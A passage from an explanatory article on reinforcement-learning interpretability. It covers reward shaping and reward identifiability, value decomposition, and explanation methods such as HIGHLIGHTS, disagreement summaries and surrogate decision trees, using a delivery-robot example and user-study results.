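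Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, apart from that of the starting state:

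[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

(If an episode ends, the final state must have a potential of zero.) The total is the same whichever action the agent takes first, so

new Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

This holds for any fixed policy, not only the best one. A potential of 50 at the junction lowers each of the robot's values there by 50, from 10.0, 9.9, 4.0 and −20 to −40.0, −40.1, −46 and −70, which leaves their order and the gaps between them unchanged.

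Shaping can change which of two states has the higher value. The best option in the open hall is worth 9.0, slightly less than the best option at the junction. If the hall's potential is zero, shaping gives the junction a far lower value than the hall, although the robot behaves the same with or without shaping. A high state value is therefore weak evidence that the agent's goal lies nearby.

Shaping also explains the earlier example of a surrogate that adds 50 to all the agent's values. In a task that never ends, with later rewards discounted by 1% per step, an extra reward of 0.5 on every step raises every value by 50. The surrogate would be a perfect copy of an agent that received this bonus, and that agent would have no reason to act differently from the original.

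Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping is the only kind that preserves the best policies in every task. This guarantee applies to the best policies, not to what an agent learns during training. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that the network's initial Q-values and the other rewards affect how well shaping guides exploration. So two agents whose rewards differ only by shaping may learn different policies if training stops early.

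### What each kind of copy determines

Skalse and colleagues worked out which rewards remain possible after an observer learns each of several quantities exactly. They assume the observer knows the discount factor and how the environment responds to each action.

| What the surrogate copies exactly | What can still vary in the reward |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in each state | Anything that keeps the same actions best |
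| Softmax probabilities | Potential shaping, and how reward is spread over an action's outcomes |
| Advantages | The same as for softmax probabilities |
| Action values | Only how reward is spread over an action's outcomes |

When the temperature is known, softmax probabilities and advantages are equally informative because each determines the other, as with the maximum-entropy agents discussed earlier. The result also holds for agents that apply a softmax to their optimal advantages, but not for ordinary PPO agents.

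Exact action values also rule out shaping, because they can be turned back into rewards:

expected reward for action a in state s = Q(s,a) − γ × (expected value of the next state and action)

If rewards depend only on the state and the action, this equation recovers the reward function completely. Designers who know the real reward can also use the equation to check the agent's values, which are inconsistent with the task wherever the recovered reward differs from the real one.

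Skalse and colleagues don't cover the ranking of actions within each state, but in their framework that ranking is at least as informative as the best action and no more informative than the advantages.

A ranking of whole policies is much more informative. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that ordering every policy by its expected return determines the reward up to shaping, positive scaling and how the reward is spread over an action's possible outcomes. The ordering includes policies that choose at random, and comparisons with these show the relative sizes of the gaps in expected return.

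Later work has found the same ambiguity in more settings. For a maximum-entropy agent with a temperature of 1, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the possible rewards as

r(s,a) = ln π(a|s) + ν(s) − γ × (expected ν(s′))

where ν can be any function of the state. Each choice of ν gives one reward that explains the policy perfectly, with ν as its state value. More data of the same kind doesn't help, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that rewards can also change freely wherever the agent has no chance of going.

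Some researchers narrow the set of possible rewards with extra assumptions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* favours simple rewards, such as ones that are zero almost everywhere. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a convention to select one reward from each set of equivalent rewards. Such a convention makes results comparable, but it isn't evidence that the agent was trained on the selected reward.

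### Two rewards with the same best action

Suppose the robot reaches a hospital ward with a parcel. It can deliver the parcel, return it to the depot or leave it in the corridor, and each choice ends the episode. The table gives four possible reward functions. Its last three columns compare each function with the first, using the tau and squared error defined earlier.

| Reward function | Deliver | Return | Leave | Tau | Value error | Advantage error |
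|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 | 2 | | | |
| Second | 10 | 2 | 5 | 0.33 | 6 | 6 |
| Third | 10 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Fourth | 0 | −5 | −8 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

Under all four, the agent delivers the parcel. A surrogate that copies only the best action therefore can't distinguish them, and neither can regret.

The first two rewards rank the second and third choices in opposite orders. If the ward is locked, an agent with the first reward takes the parcel back, while an agent with the second abandons it in the corridor. A surrogate that preserves the ranking shows this difference even while the ward is unlocked.

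The first and third rewards produce the same ranking of actions, but they differ in how returning the parcel compares with tossing a coin to decide between delivering it and leaving it. The coin toss is worth 6 under both rewards, while returning the parcel is worth 5 under the first and 9 under the third. The coin toss is therefore better than returning the parcel under the first reward and worse under the third. Advantages show this difference directly. So do softmax probabilities at a temperature of 1, which give returning the parcel a probability of 0.7% under the first reward and 27% under the third. At a temperature of 0.01, that probability is negligible under both.

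Shaping the first reward with a potential of 10 gives the fourth reward. It has by far the largest value error, but it is the only one of the three that never changes a choice between these options.

Skalse and Abate describe the same problem with comparing reward functions number by number. Two rewards can order all policies alike even when their values are far apart, and rewards with similar values can order policies in reverse. They propose a family of measures called STARC, which remove the effects of shaping and of how reward is spread over outcomes, scale both rewards to the same size, and then measure the distance between them. They prove that a small distance limits how much return is lost by optimising one reward instead of the other.

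One proposed version of the first step gives the advantage function of a fixed policy, which is another reason to compare a surrogate's advantages, rather than its raw values, with the agent's. At the junction, we can subtract the score of the agent's own choice from every score, scale the results, and halve the distance between the surrogate's and the agent's. This gives 0.61 for surrogate X, which values the stairs at 8, 0.23 for Z, which spaces its scores evenly, and 0.004 for Y, which swaps the corridors. The surrogate that adds 50 to every score gets 0. The theorem applies only when the calculation covers all states together, so these numbers are just an illustration.

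### What exact values hide

An action with a value of 2 may bring a certain reward of 2 or a 10% chance of a reward of 20. Its value and rank are the same in both cases. Skalse and colleagues show that when the reward depends on the outcome, even knowing the exact value of every action in every state is not enough to tell such cases apart.

Suppose an action leads to a common outcome 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time, and the episode then ends. Each of the three reward functions below gives the action a value of 2.

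| Reward for the common outcome | Reward for the rare outcome | Value now | Value if each outcome has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| 4.44 | −20 | 2 | −7.8 |

When the probabilities change, the three rewards give completely different values. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's outcome probabilities change, then for any expected reward we choose for that action in the new environment, some reward function produces it and still fits all the old values. A surrogate with perfect values for one building may therefore be useless for predicting what the robot's reward would favour in another.

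Observing the agent in both buildings can settle the question. If an agent trained in the second building gives the action a value of 10, the two values give two equations with two unknowns, and the only solution is 0 for the common outcome and 20 for the rare one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a general result of this kind, that when the environments differ enough, the inferred reward works in new ones even if it isn't fully determined.

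So far, the observer knows how likely each outcome is. But a learned value depends on what the agent's training led it to expect, which may be wrong. The agent could value the stairs at −20 because the penalty for falling is 20 and it expects to fall every time, or because the penalty is 200 and it expects to fall 10% of the time. If the robot avoids stairs that are safe, designers need to know whether to change the penalty or give the robot more experience of stairs.

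Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that Q-values can't generally reveal which future an agent expects. In their example, an agent first moves up or down. From either place, its next action earns 2 or 1. Both first moves are worth 2, so the value of the starting state doesn't show which route the agent expects to take. A surrogate that copies only those values can't show this either.

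They record the missing information during training in a second table, called a belief map. For each state and action, it estimates how often the agent will go on to visit each state, with later visits counting for less. The map updates whenever the Q-values do, using the same next action. If both tables start at zero, multiplying the expected visits by the rewards and adding the results gives exactly the Q-value, but this isn't guaranteed with neural networks.

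Yau and colleagues tried this on blackjack with an agent that had learned from a small, fixed set of experience. Its belief map showed that it stopped taking cards too early because it expected to go over 21 more often than a well-trained agent did. Both agents had the same reward, so the difference in behaviour came from their expectations.

### Splitting values by source of reward

Another way to make values more informative is to keep the rewards for different things separate. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the agent one action value for each type of reward. The values for an action add up to its ordinary Q-value:

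Q(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) + Q₂(s,a) + … + Qₖ(s,a)

This can show that a near-tie involves a serious trade-off. Suppose the robot's values at the junction split like this:

| | Deliveries | Collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor A | 14.0 | −4.0 | 10.0 |
| Corridor B | 10.4 | −0.5 | 9.9 |
| Difference | 3.6 | −3.5 | 0.1 |

The totals suggest that the corridors are practically interchangeable. The separate values show that the agent expects more reward from deliveries in corridor A and accepts much larger collision penalties there. A small change in the collision penalty would reverse its choice.

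Such a table becomes hard to read when there are many types of reward, so Juozapaitis and colleagues pick out the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. They then pick out the smallest set of disadvantages that takes all of those advantages together to outweigh.

The separate values are meaningful only if they all describe the same policy. In Juozapaitis and colleagues' method, the agent finds the next action with the highest total and updates every type of value as if it will take that action. An older method, HRA, updates each type using the next action that is best for that type alone. On a small grid with gold and treasure, the HRA agent stopped directly below the treasure and kept pushing against a wall. Its value for gold was calculated as if it would get the gold later, and its value for treasure as if it would take the treasure, so pushing against the wall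 appeared to leave both rewards available.

The split also exposed a fault in the moon lander agent. HRA had learned large positive values for some penalties, which can never be positive. The total value alone would probably not have revealed this.

Their own method landed safely, but the shaping rewards for speed and distance from the landing pad almost entirely determined its choices. The penalty for crashing hardly mattered, even close to the ground. Potential-based shaping cannot cause this, because it doesn't change the differences in value between actions. Either the lander's shaping wasn't strictly potential-based under the agent's own discount, or the network had estimated the shaping's effects wrongly. A surrogate that copied only the total values would not reveal the problem.

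Splitting the values by type of reward only partly separates rewards from expectations. If the sure 2 and the prize of 20 are different types of reward, the split shows which one the agent expects. If the only penalty for the stairs is 200 for falling, a value of −20 implies about a 10% chance of a fall, ignoring discounting. But if one type of reward comes in several sizes, the value for that type is still ambiguous. Yau and colleagues suggest splitting values by both future state and type of reward, which would show where the agent expects to receive each type.

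*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a value estimate together. The main drawback for a surrogate is the increase in size. With four actions and three types of reward, each leaf of a tree would hold 12 numbers instead of four. The agent also needs to learn a separate value estimate for each type of reward, because running a finished agent can show how much of each reward it earns, but not how much it expected.

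### Are learned values preferences?

An action value is a prediction of reward, so a high value doesn't mean that the action is itself one of the agent's goals. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) make a related point about people in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. A chess player may usually choose moves that capture the opponent's queen, but only because capturing it helps to win. A chess agent would give those moves high values for the same reason. Reading its ranking as a list of goals would mistake capturing the queen, which is a means of winning, for a goal in itself.

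Marklund and Van Roy also show how false beliefs can distort an inferred goal. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left side of the grid comes back on the right, so the person prefers it to move left. A learner that models the grid correctly, and assumes the person does too, will infer a large reward on the left. The same mistake is possible with an agent's advantages if training has left the agent with wrong expectations.

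One remedy is to model a person's choices as depending on the reward so far plus the person's own estimate of the reward to come. Fitting these two parts separately can recover the goal even when the estimate is wrong. However, this requires comparisons between stretches of behaviour, which a surrogate's ranking of single actions doesn't contain.

The usual reply to the objection is that an agent's predictions determine its choices. Raising another action's value above that of a DQN's first choice changes what the agent does. Juozapaitis and colleagues explain choices in terms of the learned values because the agent's preferences are based on them. The lower part of the ranking also has consequences, as at the locked ward.

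A DQN's values therefore express preferences in the narrow sense of what the agent would choose. The argument is weaker for PPO, where a separate network usually estimates state values during training but the policy picks the actions. Changing that network's estimates after training would not change the agent's actions. Even for a DQN, the ranking isn't a list of goals, because different combinations of rewards and expectations can produce the same order.

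Inferring goals also requires an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that the same behaviour usually fits many pairs of rewards and decision methods, and that preferring the simplest pair isn't enough to find the true one. It proposes learning how behaviour relates to rewards from examples where the rewards are known. This should be easier for artificial agents than for people, because researchers can train many agents on rewards they choose.

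Sometimes a researcher only needs to predict behaviour and doesn't need the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) accepts any reward that leads a player to respond to opponents in approximately the same way as the true one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies which actions an agent might take after its environment changes, given all the models of the world that are consistent with its past behaviour. For the robot at the locked ward, this would mean reporting that it might return the parcel or abandon it, unless the evidence includes how the robot ranks its second and third choices.

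## Showing people what the agent nearly did

Someone who sees the delivery robot enter corridor A may ask why it didn't take corridor B, or what would have happened if it had. Several kinds of explanation address such questions, and most use the agent's values for actions it didn't take. These values usually come from the agent itself, but a surrogate could supply them, for example when an auditor has the surrogate but not the agent's network. If the surrogate learned only from the agent's actions, however, the explanations can be wrong in ways the reader can't detect.

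### Answering "why not b?"

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why a rather than b?", where a is what the agent did and b is an alternative the person had in mind. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues propose a way to generate these explanations in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (2018). In their example, an agent crosses a grid that contains a forest, traps and a monster, and a user might ask why it goes up and then right instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up.

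The method builds a second policy that follows the user's suggestion, by adding a bonus to the agent's values for the suggested actions:

new Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) + bonus(s,a)

The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the agent returns to its usual behaviour. The method simulates both policies for a number of steps and uses classifiers to translate the results into terms such as "next to the monster" or "in the forest". The user sees the consequences that one policy has and the other doesn't.

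The bonus has to be large enough to change the agent's choice. At the junction, a bonus of slightly more than 0.1 makes the robot take corridor B, while making it take the stairs requires more than 30. Van der Waa and colleagues calculate the bonus from the difference between the two actions' immediate rewards, which doesn't always work. If neither corridor brings any reward in the first step, the bonus is zero and the robot still takes corridor A. Using the difference between the two actions' long-run values would fix this, provided those values are right.

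Surrogate X picks corridor A but values the stairs at 8 and corridor B at 0, so it can mislead a user about the agent's second choice. Suppose the user asks why the robot doesn't take some other route, and the method adds the same large bonus to the three other options. The second policy takes corridor B if it uses the agent's values, but the stairs if it uses X's. With X, the user would be told that the alternative to corridor A is a fall. That seems a good reason to choose corridor A, but it doesn't reflect the preferences of the agent, whose second choice is corridor B.

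Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the grid and asked which helped them understand the agent better. Some explanations compared the agent's choice with only the second-best action or policy, and others listed all the consequences. People tended to prefer explanations of the whole strategy to explanations of a single action, and they liked having plenty of information. The best single action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, which may account for the first preference. Participants only stated their preferences and did not have to predict anything.

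Showing the values themselves is simpler. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes this as a comparison condition in a study where people predict which path an agent will take. One example explanation gives an average value of 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down. The reader can see which path the agent prefers, but not why, or whether a difference of 0.18 is large.

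### Choosing which states to show

An agent can pass through thousands of states in an hour, most of them uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose a few short video clips that show the agent in its most important states. They score each state by the difference between its best and worst action values:

importance(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)

For an agent that always takes its best action, this is the same quantity VIPER uses to weight its training states. The method needs a simulator and the agent's values. In the experiments, it ran 50 simulated games and produced a video of five 40-step clips.

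A later version of the score subtracts the second-highest value instead of the lowest. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, use it and credit it to *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2020). The two scores disagree completely about the junction:

| | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|
| Agent at the junction | 30 | 0.1 |
| Agent in the open hall | 0.5 | 0.1 |
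| Surrogate X at the junction | 10 | 2 |
| Surrogate Y at the junction | 30 | 0.1 |
| Surrogate Z at the junction | 3 | 1 |
| Tree leaf that names only corridor A | 1 | 1 |

The junction is critical by the first score and the hall hardly matters, while both are trivial by the second. Both results are reasonable, because it matters a great deal that the robot avoids the stairs and very little which corridor it takes. The first score is useful for finding where a mistake could be serious, and the second for finding where only one action is acceptable.

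Both scores can fail when there are many actions. Amir and Amir point out that the first may not make sense then, because a single terrible action that the agent would never consider can make a state look important. The second can make an important state look unimportant. In Pong, many of the 18 available actions have the same effect, so the best action usually has an equivalent with nearly the same value, and the score is close to zero even when the ball is about to pass the paddle.

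The last row of the table shows why an action-only tree can't replace the agent here. Each leaf gives one action a probability of 1 and the others 0, so every leaf gets the same importance, and the scores provide no reason to show the junction instead of the hall. Surrogate Y does much better because both of its importance scores match the agent's, even though it picks the wrong corridor.

Amir and Amir tested their summaries on three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Participants watched summaries of two agents and chose which one should play for them, earning a small bonus for picking the better player. The videos didn't show the score. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were especially misleading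 for the easiest pair, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early.

A second experiment, with 48 people, added a version that avoids showing similar clips. For the hardest pair of agents, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with this version as with the original. Participants often explained that they had seen the weaker agent get caught by a ghost, a failure that the selection of clips had helped them notice.

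Participants' confidence did not reliably reflect how well they did. For one pair in the first experiment, participants chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary don't know what it leaves out.

### Showing where two agents disagree

Two competent agents may rate the same states as important and act the same way in them, so summarizing each agent separately can make them look alike. Amitai and Amir look for states where the agents choose different actions. They let one agent play and check at every step what the other would do. When the choices differ, the program records the second agent playing for five or ten steps, depending on the game, then returns to the point of disagreement and lets the first agent continue. Later the agents swap roles. The user sees both agents move apart on the same screen.

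Finding the disagreements requires only actions, but there are usually far too many to show. To rank them, Amitai and Amir rescale each agent's values to run from 0 to 1, add the two agents' values for any given state, and compare the states in which the two branches end:

importance = | V(end of first branch) − V(end of second branch) |

The comparison uses the end of each branch because two agents can each assign a low value to the other's choice and still reach the same state a few steps later, for instance after overtaking a car on different sides.

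The formula leaves out any reward or penalty along the way, so a collision counts only if it affects the final state. It also compares values across states, so reward shaping can distort it. Before any rescaling, the earlier shaping potential of 50 at the junction would raise the difference between the junction and the hall from 1 to 49. The scores used in HIGHLIGHTS and its later version don't have this distortion because they compare values within a single state.

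If action-only trees replaced both agents, the program could still find disagreements, subject to the trees' errors, but it couldn't rank them. When a leaf gives only one action, the highest score is always 1, so branches that end in such leaves have an importance of zero.

The same method could help compare an agent with its own surrogate. The agent's values would provide the ranking, and the summary would show whether the surrogate's mismatches are mostly harmless, like the two corridors, or include serious ones, like the fall down the stairs.

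In a first experiment, 74 people had to pick the better of two agents playing Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river. The pairs came from three agents that averaged about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. People who saw disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries. Some people in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because a single clip showed its frog jumping between logs.

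In a second experiment, 45 people saw both kinds of summary for agents driving on a motorway and judged which of two agents showed a particular trait more strongly. Disagreement summaries were significantly better for only one pair of agents. This was partly luck, because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one driver happened to contain only clips in the bottom lane. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) collects disagreements in the same way to find out how two agents' preferences differ.

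### Showing what would have happened

A similar display works for a single agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that forces the agent to take its second-ranked action at each state, then lets it continue normally for a few steps. In the paper's driving simulation, the user watches the agent's green car follow its chosen route while a red rectangle shows where the car would have gone. In the user studies, COViz followed each alternative for seven steps and selected four examples from 200 simulated drives, comparing final states in the same way as the disagreement summaries.

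The agent and the simulator produce both routes, so the consequences shown are accurate wherever the values come from. But the method needs values, or something equivalent, to identify the second-ranked action. With surrogate X, it would force the robot down the stairs. The viewer would see an accurate simulation of the fall but wrongly conclude that the robot had nearly taken the stairs. With the leaf that gives only corridor A, the other three options tie, so the route shown would depend on the program's tie-breaking rule.

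A simulator could show the result of every action instead. That is practical for four actions but confusing for 18, and the viewer still wouldn't know which alternative the agent nearly chose.

Amitai and colleagues trained agents that earned different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants had to rank these three behaviors by their importance to each agent. They saw the alternative routes, a chart that split the agent's values by type of reward, or both. In two studies, those who saw both did better than those who saw only one.

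Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, found something similar with 124 people and a simple strategy game. They scored how well participants understood the agent after seeing a chart of values by reward type, a map of the agent's attention, both, or neither. Only the group that saw both scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither.

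In some displays, the branches show what the agent will do if events turn out differently, rather than alternatives to its chosen action. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, simulate an agent many times from one starting state and combine the results into a tree of future actions. Each node shows an action, its estimated value and the probability of reaching it. A 20% probability on a branch doesn't mean the agent was 20% inclined to choose it.

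The method still uses the agent's value estimates to build this tree. When there are too many branches, it groups rare cases under a more common action, choosing the one that loses the least value by the agent's estimate. On a task of choosing which cities should start vaccinating first, following the tree scored 1.6% worse than the agent, compared with 23.0% worse for LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one state. The tree also showed that the agent favours cities where many people can still catch the disease over the most heavily infected ones, because a vaccine takes time to work. Mern and colleagues didn't test whether people understood the tree.

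Another approach changes the state but not the agent's policy. *RACCER* (2023) shows people how a situation would have to differ for the agent to take a particular action, such as chopping or shooting. After seeing ten situations with these explanations, participants correctly predicted 76.19% of the agent's actions. In his review of more than 250 papers, Saulières notes that explanations based on changed states are under-represented.

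An action-only surrogate can in principle produce them, since they depend only on where the agent switches actions. But it may put the switch in the wrong place, as some of Samadi and colleagues' surrogates often did.

### What people can predict from an action tree

*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that people can use a small tree. Participants saw a tree describing how a character moves and a maze with a position marked on it. They had to predict whether the character would go up, down, left or right, or stay put. Small trees had four or five leaves and large ones had nine or ten.

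Half the questions used a complete tree, in which every leaf names an action. The other half used a contrastive tree, in which some leaves mean "same as Alice", a character whose simple rule the participants had memorised. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

| Size of complete tree | Size of contrastive tree | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree |
|---|---|---|---|
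| Small | Small | 86% | 80% |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% |

None of these differences in accuracy is statistically significant. People were significantly faster with the complete tree when both trees were large, and when only the contrastive one was large. Contrastive trees did not do significantly better on any measure. This is evidence against making people remember a second policy, but it has little bearing on the question "why not b?", because neither tree contained information about the character's other options.

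Narayanan and colleagues' accuracy figures also exclude 36 of the 87 recruits, who failed the practice questions twice. The policies were randomly generated rules, which the trees matched in at least 99% of tested states, so the study measures how well people read an almost perfect tree. In practice, a surrogate's own errors add to the reader's. On the moon lander, one of Qian and colleagues' trees matched a DQN agent in 78% of states. If people read such a tree correctly 85% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent, the tree will both match the agent and be read correctly about two thirds of the time.

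The 2025 paper *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* tested people on a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man. SILVER starts from Shapley values, which measure how much each feature of a state contributes to the agent's decision. It groups the recorded states into nine clusters, one for each available action, and finds a state on the border between each of the 36 pairs of clusters. It then looks up the agent's action in each border state and fits a tree to these examples.

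The paper treats these as states where the agent is equally likely to choose either of two actions. If that is right, the second choice is most informative in these states, but the training data include only the first. The paper measures fidelity by action agreement, so a surrogate's fidelity score doesn't fall when it gets the second choice wrong.

In the user study, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning looked at game states and worked out which action the tree would choose. They did this four times, then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's action, so people could get a perfect score even if the tree's actions never matched the agent's. The trust ratings don't reliably measure that match either, since confidence was a poor guide to success in the HIGHLIGHTS study.

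In ReShap, Qian and colleagues dropped the border states and fitted their surrogates to all the states they recorded. They repeated the user study with 50 people, again asking four questions about one tree and measuring accuracy, response time and trust. They conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust.

However, the questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, while the tree they are meant to test first splits on whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. The values fit the 2025 tree, which splits on feature 12 at about 14,173, feature 4 at about 2,305 and feature 2 at about 6,695, so the study may have tested people on that older tree. Either way, it measured how well people could follow a tree rather than how well they understood the agent.

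The counts in a leaf of the ReShap tree are also easy to mistake for preferences. One leaf covers 76,141 recorded states. The agent took action 7 in 75,899 of them (99.7%), action 8 in 171 and action 6 in 71. Qian and colleagues' plain-language explanation of this leaf, written in the format they give to a language model, describes it as a high-certainty case for the agent. But the 99.7%, like the logistic regression's probabilities on the same game, measures how often the agent chose action 7, not how strongly it preferred it. The 171 cases also don't show that action 8 was the runner-up, because they are states where it was the agent's first choice.

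### An agent that never changes its action

Agreement is least informative for the agents that Qian and colleagues trained with A2C. The Ms. Pac-Man agent took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, and the Road Runner agent took action 4 in all 278,159. Each surrogate tree is a single leaf, and the linear model for Ms. Pac-Man is f(x) = 8. The researchers couldn't fit a logistic regression because it needs examples of at least two actions.

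Perfect agreement is trivial here, as noted earlier, but the loss of information about the alternatives is a bigger problem. An A2C agent assigns a probability to every action in every state. Even if action 8 is always the most probable, the second most probable action may change as a ghost approaches, and its probability may come close to that of action 8 in some states but not others. A surrogate trained on the probabilities could show these differences, though they are only an indirect guide to reward. One trained on the actions can't learn them, because action 8 is the label for every training example.

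### The case for showing only actions

An action tree is short. With nine actions, a ten-leaf tree needs ten labels, while a tree of the same size that shows every value needs 90 numbers. Representing those values accurately will usually take more leaves too. Someone who only wants to know what the robot will do next doesn't need most of that information, and in the maze study, people who could read trees predicted actions well without it.

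That study is weaker evidence that shorter is better. Accuracy was about the same with complete trees of nine or ten leaves as with those of four or five, although the policies also differed. A somewhat larger tree might do no harm, but Narayanan and colleagues didn't test leaves that contain several numbers.

Action trees are also easier to check. A claim such as "the robot never takes the stairs" depends only on the actions it takes and where they lead. The model checker that Farooq and Iqbal ran on their drone controllers needed no action values. Adding values to the leaves would give the software more data to handle without letting it prove anything more, except claims about the values themselves.

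An action-only surrogate also can't mislead people about the alternatives if it doesn't show any. A tree that names only corridor A is less informative than one that displays a wrong value for the stairs, but it is safer to read. A program can still mislead people if it adds leaf counts or classifier probabilities and presents them as showing the agent's second choices.

### The case for showing values

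The argument for values is strongest when something prevents the agent from taking its usual action, as at the locked ward. If someone closes corridor A, a tree that learned only actions still outputs corridor A, while a surrogate with accurate values shows what the robot will do instead. Such a surrogate can also warn people that a state contains a disastrous option.

The HIGHLIGHTS experiments support the idea that values help people anticipate failures, since clips chosen by value helped participants identify the weaker player. The COViz studies support showing alternatives, at least together with the reasons for the agent's choice. Both used values from the agents themselves rather than from a surrogate, so the results show how accurate copies could be used but don't show that a small tree would be accurate enough.

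An explanation based on the agent's values also reflects the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly valued the stairs at 5, the difference between its best and worst options at the junction would fall from 30 to 6. A summary might then leave out the junction, even though people most need to see what the agent does there when it doesn't recognise the danger. Amir and Amir recognise this weakness and suggest combining importance scores from several agents.

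The most direct test would be to ask people to name an agent's second choice, but no published study appears to have done this. In existing studies, participants have instead predicted an agent's next action, worked out a tree's output, chosen the better of two players or ranked an agent's goals. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people predicted what an agent would do next in StarCraft II, but the researchers used the task mainly to make participants think about the agent before they wrote their own explanations.

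The missing study would be easy to run with a DQN agent. Participants would see a state in which the agent's preferred action is unavailable and predict what it will do instead. One group would have a tree of actions and another a tree of values, and the correct answer would be the agent's second-ranked action. States where the second and third options are nearly tied would need separate scoring, as would states like the junction, where common sense is enough to rule out the stairs. The most useful questions would have a surprising second choice, because people who saw only the agent's first choices would have little basis for predicting it.
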